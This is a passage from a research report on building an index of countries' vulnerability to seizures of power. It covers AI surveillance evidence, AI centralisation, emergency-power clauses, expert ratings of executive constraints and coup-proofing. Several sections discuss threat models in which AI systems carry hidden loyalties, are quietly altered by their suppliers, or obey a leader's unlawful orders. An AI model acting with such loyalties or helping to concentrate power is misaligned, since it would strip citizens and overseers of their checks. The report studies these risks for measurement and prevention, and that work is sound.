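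The country score with a supplier-dependence indicator is the best design to publish first. It keeps the national data and covers the most obvious foreign exposure without requiring claims about what happens inside companies. The builder could test a matrix on a few countries that publish their defence contracts. The United States and China should have separate developer scores from the start, even if the ranges are very wide, because national scores alone would hide differences between the companies that many other states depend on.

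## Whether AI adoption raises or lowers vulnerability

Every indicator in the index needs a sign, which shows whether a higher value makes a country more or less vulnerable. A legislature's power to remove the president clearly makes a country less vulnerable to a seizure of power by the president. The sign for a government's use of AI is not obvious. AI could give the president a workforce that never refuses an order, but it could also help auditors detect a president's attempt to build such a workforce.

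Some indices are built on the assumption that AI adoption lowers vulnerability. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) scores each jurisdiction on "democracy and AI governance infrastructure", and a better rank for government AI readiness raises that score. A government that became better at using AI could therefore score higher even if it used AI to track opposition politicians.

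### How AI could push either way

AI might replace many of the people needed for surveillance. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had almost 100,000 employees in 1989 and between 500,000 and two million informants, in a country of about 16 million, according to CNAS's *The Digital Dictators* (2020). Any of them could have leaked a secret or ignored an instruction. Software that reads messages and tracks movements needs far fewer people, and a leader who can watch ministers, generals and judges this way can remove opponents before they organise.

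Exclusive access to the best models could also help a plotter in court. Davidson and colleagues expect such models to be good at finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. A president whose lawyers had a much better model than the opposition's might find loopholes faster than the courts could close them.

But AI could also make it harder to seize power. A legislature's audit office could use it to read every defence contract and spot payments to a unit that answers only to the president, and investigators could use it to look for officers who move fuel and ammunition without orders. If newspapers, courts and opposition parties had models as good as the government's, the government would lose its exclusive access, which is why Davidson and colleagues want developers to share their capabilities with several independent groups. AI might also help a government pay pensions on time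 and run better hospitals, which could make it more legitimate. Low legitimacy was one of the three causes in Belkin and Schofer's index of coup risk, so better services may give officers less of an excuse for a coup.

Governments can also use most of these benefits to tighten their control. A tool for finding corruption also gives a president a list of rivals to prosecute. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) reports that Chinese censors often leave up complaints about local corruption, which lets the party monitor its own officials. It also describes "smart cities" that improve public services while making it easier to deny those services to critics.

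### The same system against different plotters

Suppose Corvia's president buys a system that monitors the phones of army officers and politicians. Officers find it harder to plan a coup without his knowledge, so their chance of success falls from 40% to 20%. The president also finds it easier to remove the checks on his own power, so his chance of success rises from 30% to 50%. Whether the system raises or lowers Corvia's vulnerability, the probability that an attempt succeeds, depends on who is likely to make the attempt.

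If officers make three quarters of the attempts, vulnerability falls:

Before: 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.375

After: 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.275

If the president makes three quarters of them, it rises:

Before: 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.325

After: 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.425

The surveillance purchase moves the result by ten percentage points in either direction, depending on the assumed mix of perpetrators. Nobody knows the right mix for AI-enabled seizures, so an indicator that always counts surveillance systems as raising vulnerability, or always as lowering it, would rest on an unstated guess about who the plotter is.

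### Evidence from digital repression

Research on AI and political control mostly concerns incumbents and crowds. Frantz and colleagues studied dictatorships from 2001 to 2017, measuring digital repression by combining six expert ratings from Varieties of Democracy, a research project on political systems. The ratings cover how far a government censors, monitors and shuts down social media, filters and shuts down the internet, and replaces popular platforms with ones it controls. None of them measures AI directly.

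When a dictatorship increased its digital repression by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of a protest the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, a modest effect given that the average chance was 58%. Torture and political killings rose too, which suggests that governments used the new tools to choose their targets and still needed people to carry out the violence.

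The results on survival are weaker. Dictatorships that used more digital repression were less likely to collapse. One extra unit of digital repression was associated with a fall of about 1.3 percentage points in the yearly risk of collapse, from a baseline of 3.7%. But this result wasn't statistically significant under two other standard methods. When Frantz and colleagues looked at changes within each regime over time, the effect was close to zero. Their data included only 41 collapses, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

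Even with a clear result, it would have been hard to decide whether AI adoption should raise or lower a country's vulnerability score. A dictatorship can collapse because of a coup, a protest movement or a lost election. If surveillance prevents all three, the country is less vulnerable to a coup by its officers, but the dictator is more entrenched, and the index covers entrenchment too.

The balance between these threats has also changed. Coups ended about a third of the 198 dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests ended 16%. Of those that fell between 2001 and 2017, coups ended only 9% and protests ended 23%. These figures don't cover the African coups after 2019, so they are a poor reason to ignore the threat from officers today.

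### Facial recognition in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched reports of local unrest in China with government purchases from facial-recognition companies, including 28,023 contracts related to public security. Prefectures, a unit of local government, bought more of this AI in the quarter after unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations.

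It is harder to tell whether the AI reduced unrest. Police buy it where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison might show more unrest in places with more AI. Beraja and colleagues therefore used weather that makes protests more likely, particularly on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China. They tested whether such weather produced less unrest in prefectures whose police already had more AI.

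Favourable weather raised unrest less in prefectures where police had more AI. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, an increase of one standard deviation in favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With a stock one standard deviation above average, unrest rose by 0.69 standard deviations, about a quarter less. A combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras cut the weather's effect by about half, while cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest.

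Although the weather is random, AI purchases are not, so prefectures with more AI may have differed in other ways. For example, well-run local governments may have both bought more technology and had fewer protests. Beraja and colleagues checked this by looking at AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no similar effect. This strengthens the case that police AI was the cause. It also means that a single count of government AI would be misleading, because it would treat a hospital's system as changing vulnerability in the same direction as a police force's.

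Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is some of the best evidence that AI can reduce a government's need for people in its security forces, but hiring fewer police is very different from replacing soldiers during a coup. The study also provides little evidence about plots by insiders, who don't need to gather in a public square. But crowds matter after a seizure. A general strike helped to bring down Kapp, and a future coup leader with police AI might find it easier to identify the organisers.

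### Trade, incidents and six government systems

A later cross-country study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI, especially from China and especially after domestic unrest. The imports coincided with a decline in the quality of political institutions.

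In an article on interest.co.nz, the researchers say they think a regime that wants more control buys surveillance AI and weakens its institutions at the same time, so they don't read the link between the two as causal. If they are right, surveillance AI imports may be a good warning sign of a leader's intentions but a poor measure of standing vulnerability.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu 2026) raises a different problem, which affects how an index could collect its data. Niu followed ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024 and compared how far each government had moved its services online with whether a public database recorded any AI failures in the country. In the main analysis, which had 80 observations, a rise of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale of online services went with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of a recorded failure the following year.

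This result is only weakly significant. A stricter test found an effect in the same direction, but it covered only six of the countries. Niu also found no clear link between online services and the number of recorded failures per person. The more digitised governments may have been safer, or they may have dealt with failures quietly, and Niu accepts that the data cannot show which. The study doesn't measure seizures of power or the survival of governments, but it is a good reason not to treat a short list of public AI scandals as a sign of safety.

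*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six government and police systems in detail. It finds features that help authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. For example, the Moscow metro's face-payment system, Sfera, began as a convenience for passengers, but by 2022 it had led to the detention of 141 residents for taking part in protests. Amsterdam, by contrast, dismantled its welfare-fraud system after a series of bias audits.

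Six cases cannot show how often AI adoption raises or lowers vulnerability. Sania and colleagues chose systems for surveillance, predictive policing or information control, and left the features that might prevent abuse for later work. Their comparison is more useful for showing how safeguards fail.

### Signs by perpetrator

The table shows the likely effect of each kind of AI on vulnerability to each perpetrator. "Argument" means the sign is based on reasoning about how a seizure would work.

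| Perpetrator | Surveillance AI | Administrative AI | Military autonomy | AI held by courts and legislatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Raises: reduces unrest (evidence) and helps remove rivals and judges (argument) | Raises if it replaces officials who could refuse (argument) | Raises if the leader can command it alone (argument) | Lowers (argument) |
| Military officers | Lowers if civilians control it, raises if the officers do (argument) | Raises if a junta could govern without the civil service (argument) | Raises if a few officers can command it, lowers if they need outside approval (argument) | Lowers slightly: may expose a plot but cannot stop troops (argument) |
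| AI company leaders | Raises if the company keeps access to the data (argument) | Raises if the company can secretly change the system (argument) | Raises if the systems have secret loyalties (argument) | Lowers if a different company supplies it (argument) |

Only one of the table's twelve cells has direct evidence, and that evidence covers half of the cell's claim. The builder should publish the table with the index so that readers can see which signs they might reasonably dispute.

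Only the last column shows lower vulnerability in every row. In the other columns, whether vulnerability rises or falls usually depends on who controls the system. This suggests that the index should measure control directly and give adoption a smaller role.

### Measuring AI centralisation

AI centralisation, the degree to which the AI systems a state depends on answer to few people, has two parts. One is dependence: how much of the state's critical work AI does, in a way that people couldn't quickly take back. The other is concentration of control. A simple version multiplies them, with dependence between 0 and 1 and concentration between 0 and 100:

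Arden: 1.0 × 90 = 90

Belmar: 0.8 × 50 = 40

Corvia: 0.2 × 100 = 20

Corvia's president controls every AI system the state has, but those systems do little critical work. If Corvia doubled its dependence on AI from 0.2 to 0.4 and nobody else gained any control, its score would rise from 20 to 40. The same change in a country with a concentration of 10 would raise the score only from 2 to 4. Adoption therefore matters most where few people control the AI systems, and the index no longer needs a separate rule for whether adoption raises or lowers vulnerability.

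This formula misses the danger from a developer with exclusive access to a powerful model that the state doesn't yet use. The separate developer scores for the United States and China would have to cover it.

Sania and colleagues define centralisation differently, by how far executive authorities control a system and how many data sources it connects. The index should also count control by company leaders, who are outside the executive. It should record data connections separately, because they indicate how powerful a system is, not who can direct it.

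Four indicators could measure concentration.

**Who can command the system.** The builder should record the smallest number of people who could together redirect a system or remove its restrictions, counting engineers who can update it remotely. The formal chain of command may leave out people with real control, and it belongs mainly to the component on the security forces. Niu gives the example of Tang China, where emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and their office became more powerful than the chancellor's. A company or official who controls what an AI assistant shows to ministers could gain influence in a similar way.

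Spreading a system among many operators doesn't always solve the problem. Flock Safety, an American company, has licence-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities, and its customers own the data they collect. Sania and colleagues found that this makes it hard to say who is responsible for abuse, and that informal sharing still lets federal agencies obtain data that state laws are meant to protect. The relevant number is how many people can use the whole network, which may be much smaller than the number of customers.

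**How many suppliers there are.** The largest supplier's share, which the index needs anyway to show dependence on foreign companies, doesn't reveal how the rest is divided. The effective number of suppliers does. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares:

Arden (0.9 and 0.1): 1 ÷ (0.81 + 0.01) = 1.2

Belmar (0.5 and 0.5): 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 2

If Belmar kept its largest supplier and split the other half equally among five companies, the figure would rise to 3.3. Companies that build on the same underlying model should count as one, since their systems could all inherit the same secret loyalty.

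**Vulnerability depends partly on whether someone logs orders and can refuse them.** A written rule is not enough. The Israeli military said that analysts reviewed the targets suggested by Lavender, its system for identifying militants in Gaza, but investigative reports that Sania and colleagues cite describe analysts spending 20 seconds on a target, just to check that it was male. Police who search Flock's data have to record a reason, but the reasons are often too vague to audit. The builder should look for logs held by an outside body, and for cases in which somebody refused an order or was punished for misuse.

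The same applies when the AI itself is supposed to refuse unlawful orders. Davidson and colleagues imagine military robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. A country should get little credit for such a system until independent testers have given it unlawful orders and published how it responded.

The effect of AI adoption on vulnerability depends partly on whether oversight bodies have equal access. Courts, legislatures and audit offices need models as capable as the executive's, access to the same records, and staff who can use both. If the president's office can cancel their AI contracts or read their queries, their access isn't independent. Budgets, contracts and laws can show some of this, but a legislature with excellent formal access may never use it.

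### Why readiness scores are a poor substitute

Borrowing a published score of AI readiness would be much easier. The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, measures how prepared a government is to use AI in public services, and its 2023 edition covered 193 countries. *The Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index (GARI)* (Alalaq, 2025) describes the index's three parts as government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) lists the five components of the OECD.AI Index for 38 countries: research and development, infrastructure, jobs and skills, policy, and international co-operation.

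If Arden's president put every government AI system under his personal command, none of these parts would directly measure the change. Arden's readiness score could even rise if he announced a national AI strategy and a new data centre at the same time. High-income countries also score far better than others on the technology part of the Oxford index, so using the index to measure danger would partly penalise countries for being rich. At most, a readiness score could help estimate dependence where better data are missing, and even there it would measure preparation more than use.

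The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) comes closer because it covers government frameworks, their implementation and the work of civil society. It also takes points off a country's final score for AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. A vulnerability index could apply a similar penalty for, say, an armed system that one person can command alone.

But *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), the index's methodology, covers whether governance measures exist and what they contain. Israel's published account of Lavender included a review by analysts, and a score based on it would miss the 20-second checks. The index also relies on public evidence, so a government could avoid the deduction by keeping the system secret.

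## Coding emergency powers and limits on the executive

The gap between published rules and what officials do is much older than AI. To measure the limits on a head of government, some political scientists score the clauses of the constitution, while others ask experts how courts and legislatures actually behave. The executive constraints component needs both kinds of evidence, and some new questions about AI.

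### Turning a constitution into a number

Emergency clauses are a good place to start because they let a leader legally set aside ordinary limits. About nine in ten countries have them in their constitutions. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2024) combines six features of these clauses into an Index of Emergency Powers, which covers 351 past and present constitutions. Three features concern how easily a government can declare an emergency, and the other three concern what it gains by doing so. The index is the average of the six scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a higher value means more power for the executive.

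The French constitution of 1958, for example, has two kinds of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt's rule is to code the one that gives the government more power. Under Article 36, the government can declare a state of siege but needs Parliament's consent to extend it beyond 12 days. Article 16 is much broader, so it is the one to code.

| Feature | Highest score | French text | Points | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
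| Who declares | 2: the executive | Article 16: the president, after consulting the prime minister, the heads of both houses and the Constitutional Council | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| Who approves | 3: nobody | Article 16: consultation only | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Conditions | 3: "internal security" or "general danger" | Article 16: a grave threat to the Republic's institutions, independence, territory or treaty commitments, which also interrupts the work of public authorities | 2 of 3, as a threat to the constitutional system | 0.67 |
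| Dissolving parliament | 1: allowed | Article 16: forbidden | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Suspending rights | 3: all rights | Article 16: "measures required by these circumstances", with no mention of rights | 1 of 3, as vague | 0.33 |
| Censorship and expropriation | 2: taking property without due compensation | Not mentioned in Article 16; Article 17 of the 1789 Declaration of Rights, which is part of the constitution, requires compensation | 0 of 2 | 0 |

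(1 + 1 + 0.67 + 0 + 0.33 + 0) ÷ 6 = 0.50

This is an illustrative reading of the text, and Bjørnskov and Voigt's own score for France may differ. Two rows are debatable. A coder could treat the conditions as "general danger", and could read "measures required by these circumstances" as allowing the president to suspend any right. Both rows would then score 1, raising the total to 0.67. Bjørnskov and Voigt place the 1958 constitution in a group they label "rights suspenders", so they probably read the clause more broadly.

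France would rank below both Kenya and Guinea on the first reading and above both on the second, since Kenya's 2010 constitution scores 0.55 and Guinea's, from the same year, scores 0.66. The builder should have two people code each constitution separately and publish both results where the coders disagree.

France, like most countries with emergency clauses in their constitutions, lets one person declare an emergency. By 2017, 81% of constitutions with such clauses gave this power to the head of state, up from 59% in 1950. France also forbids dissolving parliament during an emergency, which only 15% of emergency clauses explicitly do.

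Bjørnskov and Voigt also discuss who can end an emergency and who checks the government's conduct during one, but the score includes neither. This is a serious gap for an index of power seizures. President de Gaulle invoked Article 16 in April 1961, after a group of generals tried to seize power in Algiers. The revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the emergency powers until the end of September. A 2008 amendment lets sixty members of either house ask the Constitutional Council, after 30 days, whether the conditions still hold, but it does not affect France's score.

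Elections are missing as well. International IDEA's *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a guide for people drafting constitutions, notes that some emergency clauses let a government postpone elections. The builder should add one item for postponing elections and another for time limits on emergencies. In 2017, about 36% of constitutions set a time limit or required the legislature to approve any extension.

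### When practice departs from the text

Democracies and autocracies have the same average score on the Index of Emergency Powers, 0.31. Bjørnskov and Voigt suggest that autocrats may overstep the written limits without political consequences. If so, a country's emergency clause alone is weak evidence of how safe it is.

The index covers only the constitution, so it leaves out powers that governments draw from ordinary laws, decrees and customs. France spent almost two years under a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, during which police could search homes without a judge's warrant. The government relied on a 1955 law and never invoked Article 16 of the constitution. In India, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, a series of presidential orders under Narendra Modi's government amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

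A check can be weak even when everyone observes it. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree with no end date. The government had asked parliament for approval, as a well-designed clause would require, but Orbán's party had a two-thirds majority there.

The written text still matters, because an order with a legal basis is harder for an official to refuse. It could matter even more when AI systems carry out the orders, because a military system trained to reject unlawful orders would presumably accept any order that an emergency clause made lawful.

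### Asking experts how the limits work

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), the project whose ratings of digital repression Frantz and colleagues used, has the most detailed data on practice. Its March 2026 release covers events up to the end of 2025. V-Dem (2026) lists nine indicators in the two indices that matter most here:

- Judicial constraints: whether the executive respects the constitution, whether the government complies with the high court and with other courts, and how independent the high court and lower courts are.
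- Legislative constraints: whether the legislature questions officials, whether it investigates the executive, whether opposition parties in the legislature can exercise oversight, and whether other bodies, such as an ombudsman, would investigate wrongdoing.

*Methodology* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) explains how V-Dem collects its ratings. The project tries to find at least five experts for each question in each country, and at least three of the five should normally be citizens or permanent residents. The experts work separately, choose from a set of defined answers and record how confident they are.

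Experts on different countries may apply different standards. Suppose Arden's expert gives Arden's legislature 3 out of 4 for investigating the executive, and Belmar's expert gives Belmar's legislature 2. Both then rate the same description of an invented legislature, and Arden's expert gives it 3 while Belmar's gives it 2. Belmar's expert is probably stricter, so the two real legislatures may be equally good.

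V-Dem makes a more sophisticated version of this correction for all its experts at once. Besides the invented cases, it uses several hundred experts who have rated more than one country. A statistical model treats the quality of the legislature as a latent variable, which can't be observed directly, and each rating as an imperfect sign of it. The model gives less weight to experts whose ratings often conflict with everyone else's. V-Dem publishes a best estimate and a range that has a 68% chance of containing the true value.

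On both indices a higher score means stronger limits, so the builder has to reverse them. Here the three invented countries get equal weight on each measure, which is only a placeholder:

| | Judicial constraints | Legislative constraints | Emergency powers | Weakness of executive constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.14 | (7 + 9 + 14) ÷ 3 = 10 |
| Belmar | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.48 | (38 + 34 + 48) ÷ 3 = 40 |
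| Corvia | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.65 | (85 + 90 + 65) ÷ 3 = 80 |

If the published range for Belmar's legislative constraints ran from 0.57 to 0.75, its component score could be from 37 to 43, even if the other two measures were exact. A country scoring 42 would therefore not be clearly worse than Belmar.

Of the nine indicators, the one for whether the executive respects the constitution deserves its own column. More than half of its variation is unrelated to the other four judicial indicators, a larger share than for any of those four. It therefore probably has less influence on the combined index, although it is the indicator closest to an executive coup.

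The ratings can also change quickly. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States' rating for legislative constraints fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over a century. The constitution's text did not change, so a score for the written law would have stayed the same. The builder therefore needs to update this component every year, though a sudden fall may reflect a concentration of power that is already under way.

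Polity, an older dataset, rates executive constraints on a single scale from 1, for a leader with unlimited authority, to 7, where another body such as the legislature is at least as powerful as the leader. The scores have no uncertainty ranges and stop in 2018. Polity can also count the army as a check on the leader in coup-prone countries. An army that strong does limit a president, but it may also be the group most likely to remove one. Polity is more useful for studying past coups than for scoring countries today.

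### Emergencies and democratic decline

Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, tested whether states of emergency go along with democratic decline. They followed 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The effect is relative. If the chance of erosion in an ordinary year were 5%, it would be about 8% in a year with an emergency:

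0.05 × 1.59 = 0.08

*Autocratization by Decree* (2020), a second edition, argues that emergencies suit leaders who want to weaken democratic institutions because they can do so while appearing to follow the constitution. *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, an article by the same authors, uses Turkey as its example. After a failed coup in July 2016, the Turkish government declared an emergency that lasted two years, and it dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree.

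It is hard to tell how much damage the emergency itself does. A war or an attempted coup can lead to an emergency and also harm democracy in other ways, and a leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency to do so. Lührmann and Rooney allow for this when they compare emergencies to a fever, a symptom of decline that may also speed it up.

Their study compares democracies with and without a declared emergency. It doesn't test whether permissive constitutions are more dangerous than strict ones, so the builder can't use the 59% figure as a weight for the Index of Emergency Powers. A recent emergency is more like a trigger than a standing condition, and the builder could show it as a warning next to the score. An emergency that a government has renewed for years is effectively part of the political system and belongs in the score.

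### Whether the experts have become too pessimistic

V-Dem's scores have fallen over the past decade, but Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, suspect that part of the fall comes from experts becoming more pessimistic. Using measures that require little judgement, they found little sign of a global decline. Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. Formal limits on executives have held steady or grown slightly since the end of the Cold War, and leaders evade term limits no more often than before.

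Little and Meng point out that V-Dem's model assumes each expert's standards stay the same over time. If years of news about Hungary made experts on other countries harsher, the model would record a decline in those countries that had not happened. The experts also disagree with one another, and their ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 typically differ from the average by almost one point.

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues defend V-Dem's approach in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. V-Dem's experts answer narrow questions, which general pessimism should affect less than a question about democracy as a whole. Its model also reduces the influence of a few experts who suddenly become harsher. Knutsen and colleagues tested whether the experts had grown more pessimistic and found no evidence that they had. They also argue that today's elected leaders tend to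 weaken courts, the press and civil society gradually, and that simple facts about elections can miss this.

But they concede that if all the experts on a country became stricter at the same time, the model probably could not correct for it. Since 2020, V-Dem has asked new experts who rate recent years to rate selected earlier dates too, going back to 1900. It hopes this longer view will keep their standards steady.

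Little and Meng accept that democracy may be declining in ways that only judgement can detect, and they say in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that they wanted to start a debate rather than settle it. Their warning about experts is harder to dismiss than their figures on formal limits, which are the weakest part of the case for an index like this one because a president can ignore a legislature without changing the constitution.

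If every expert became harsher by the same amount, the ranking for 2026 would hardly change, but a comparison between 2026 and 2036 would be misleading. If experts became harsher towards some countries than others, perhaps those often in the news, the ranking would be distorted too. The index's builder could guard against both problems by publishing a few counts next to the ratings, such as how many emergency decrees each government issued and how many court rulings it openly defied.

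### Three proposed items on AI

Neither V-Dem's nine indicators nor the items in the Index of Emergency Powers cover AI. A legislature could therefore score well for questioning officials even if the president had replaced many of them with software, which committees cannot summon.

The following proposed items still need to be tested on a full set of countries. Each is scored from 0 to 3, and higher scores mean greater vulnerability. Where several laws apply, the coder should use the most permissive one, as Bjørnskov and Voigt do.

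| Proposed item | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the executive give AI the work of officials without the legislature's consent? | No: each use needs its own statute | It needs a legal basis, but can create one by regulation | It only has to notify the legislature | Yes, without any limit |
| Must government AI refuse unlawful orders? | Yes, and independent testers must check that it does | Yes, but without independent tests | No, but a human operator must refuse | Neither the AI nor an operator must refuse |
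| Can the executive use emergency or defence powers over private computing power and AI models? | Only with prior approval from the legislature or a court | Yes, but the order lapses within 30 days unless the legislature approves it | It can demand priority or access without approval | It can take full control without approval or a time limit |

German law is a useful test of the first two. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only where a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion. That provision can be a ministerial regulation issued under powers delegated by parliament, so the section scores 1. However, the section covers formal decisions such as permits, not surveillance systems or armed drones, so the coder would have to search police and defence law before giving Germany a score.

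Section 11 of Germany's Soldiers Act forbids soldiers to obey an order if doing so would be a crime. This duty applies to people, so a drone with a human operator would score 2 on the unlawful-orders item, but the score would rise to 3 if the army removed the operator, even with no change in the law. The coder therefore needs to record both the statute and how the army uses the drone.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that the US Congress has renewed many times, is a test of the third item. Section 101 allows the president to make companies put defence contracts ahead of other work, and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. It doesn't require a declared emergency or a vote in Congress for each order. A president could plausibly use it to claim priority use of a cloud company's computers, which would score 2. The section doesn't mention AI models,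 and it is unclear whether a president could use it to make a developer remove a model's restrictions. Until a court decides, the coder should publish a range of 2 to 3.

Adding these items could change a country's result considerably. Suppose Arden scored 1, 3 and 2. That is 6 points out of 9, or 67 on a scale of 100. If the AI items made up a quarter of the component, Arden's score would more than double:

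0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 67 = 24

Such a large change should not rest on untested questions. The builder should first publish the AI items separately, leaving Arden's component score at 10, and add them to the score once independent coders reading the same laws mostly agree on the points.

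## Measuring control of the security forces

Soldiers may obey unlawful orders even when the law requires them to refuse, so the index also has to measure who commands the people with weapons and who could stop them. When Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang tried to seize power in Gabon in 2019, interior troops and the gendarmerie, a militarised police force, did much to defeat him. *Coup-proofing* (Jin, 2024) notes that forces like these normally answer to the interior minister, not to the army's commanders.

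Counterbalancing, in which a ruler keeps some armed forces outside the regular military's chain of command, is the most common form of coup-proofing. Rulers also purge officers, give cabinet posts to civilians and cut military budgets. Some scholars count generous military spending as well, because contented officers have less reason to rebel. Jin excludes it because the same money makes an army better able to carry out a coup.

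### Counting rival forces

The formula that gave Arden's effective number of AI suppliers also works for armed forces. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster (2017), in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*, list every organisation that can fight on the ground, including paramilitaries, and work out each one's share of the personnel. They count regular troops and active reserves but not standing reserves. The effective number of forces is again 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If the army has 70% of the personnel, the gendarmerie 20% and a presidential guard 10%, the result is:

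1 ÷ (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 1 ÷ 0.54 = 1.85

A country with a single force scores 1.

The formula accounts for the size of each force but not its location. Suppose a guard of 2,000 protects the palace in a country with an army of 100,000. The effective number is 1.04, barely above the 1 it would be without the guard, even though the guard may be the only force between the plotters and the president. Earlier measures of counterbalancing also counted regular forces such as the army and the marines, which may have the same commander. Jin adds that scholars have questioned the consistency of the usual source, the International Institute for Strategic Studies' *Military Balance*.

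The State Security Forces dataset, which De Bruin (2021) presents in *Mapping coercive institutions*, avoids some of these problems. It covers 375 forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010, and records how each force is commanded, staffed, equipped and deployed. She drew on more than 2,200 sources, including government documents and the memoirs of coup participants, as she explains in *6+1 Questions* (2021). The data show whether a country has units that report to the government through a body separate from the regular military, and whether any units outside the military's command are stationed within 60 miles of the capital. The guard of 2,000 would count fully on both measures.

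The data stop in 2010, so the index's builder would have to update them and add the missing countries. This is manageable, with three or four forces per country.

### Whether counterbalancing works

Three studies of counterbalancing reach different conclusions. Powell, one of the two scholars behind the coup dataset, covered 1961 to 2000 in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) and concluded that coup-proofing deters coups. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, studied 1975 to 1999 and expected the risk to fall until a country had about two equally strong forces, then rise again. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, combined an early version of her data with sixteen case studies. The table gives Powell's results as Jin reports them:

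| Study | What it measured | Coup attempts | Success of coups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell | Effective number of ground forces | No significant link | No significant link |
| Powell | Presence of paramilitary forces | Less likely | Less likely |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | Division of the military into rival organisations | Less likely up to about two equal forces, then more likely | No robust link |
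| De Bruin | Security forces that counterbalance the military | No fewer; more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new force | Less likely |

The results on coup attempts are hard to reconcile, but paramilitaries and other forces outside the army made coups less likely to succeed. An even division of military strength had no clear effect on success. De Bruin's coding of independent forces near the capital is therefore the better main measure, with the effective number as a secondary one.

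Counterbalancing could defeat a coup in two ways. Commanders of separate forces rarely meet, so plotters find it harder to coordinate. Members of a rival force also have reason to resist, because new rulers might demote them or disband the force. According to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's later book, twelve of the sixteen coup attempts she studied failed. She found that the threat of resistance mattered much more than coordination problems.

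Coup attempts also become more likely after a ruler creates a new force, but the reason is less clear. De Bruin thinks the army resents the new force, but she accepts that her data cannot rule out the possibility that rulers create new forces when they already expect a coup. The type of force seems to matter. New popular militias and intelligence services were associated with a higher risk the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect.

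Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, looks at when dictators take this risk. He argues that they are more likely to increase counterbalancing after a failed coup against them, and finds a statistically significant but moderate effect. He uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in counterbalancing in countries after a failed coup with the change over the same period in countries without one. If he is right, a country may have many rival forces because it was recently in danger, so a simple comparison between countries could make counterbalancing look less effective than it is.

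In this index, vulnerability means the chance that an attempt succeeds, so independent forces should lower a country's score for a coup by army officers. A new force should appear as a warning next to the score, because it probably affects whether officers attempt a coup. The warning matters even where the force would probably defeat them. Albrecht's *The Myth of Coup-proofing* (2015), on the Middle East and North Africa, argues that coup-proofing gives rulers more time but does not remove the general risk of a coup. De Bruin also finds that coup attempts are more likely to escalate into civil war where an armed counterweight exists.

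De Bruin says her book concerns traditional military coups and not self-coups, so it cannot show whether forces such as a presidential guard raise or lower the risk of a coup by the president. A guard that would fight rebellious generals might also help the president close parliament.

Suppose Corvia has the same three forces, with 70%, 20% and 10% of the personnel, and the president personally commands the gendarmerie and the guard. Those two forces could resist a seizure of power by the army's generals, but only the army could resist one by the president, and it may not if its generals owe him their jobs. The builder should count a force as a counterweight only against perpetrators who do not command it, and so keep separate results for officers and heads of state.

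### Estimating coup-proofing from sixteen signs

A ruler who cannot create a rival force may purge officers instead, so a count of forces misses part of what protects a government from its army. Jin treats coup-proofing as a latent variable, like the quality of a legislature in V-Dem's model. He estimates it from 16 items, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0) in a country in a given year:

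- Eight concern security forces: a presidential guard, secret police, militarised police, interior troops, a militia, border guards, units outside the regular military's command, and such units near the capital.
- Six record whether civilians, instead of serving officers, hold cabinet posts: defence, interior, justice, foreign affairs, other security posts and other non-security posts.
- One records whether the leader purged military officers that year.
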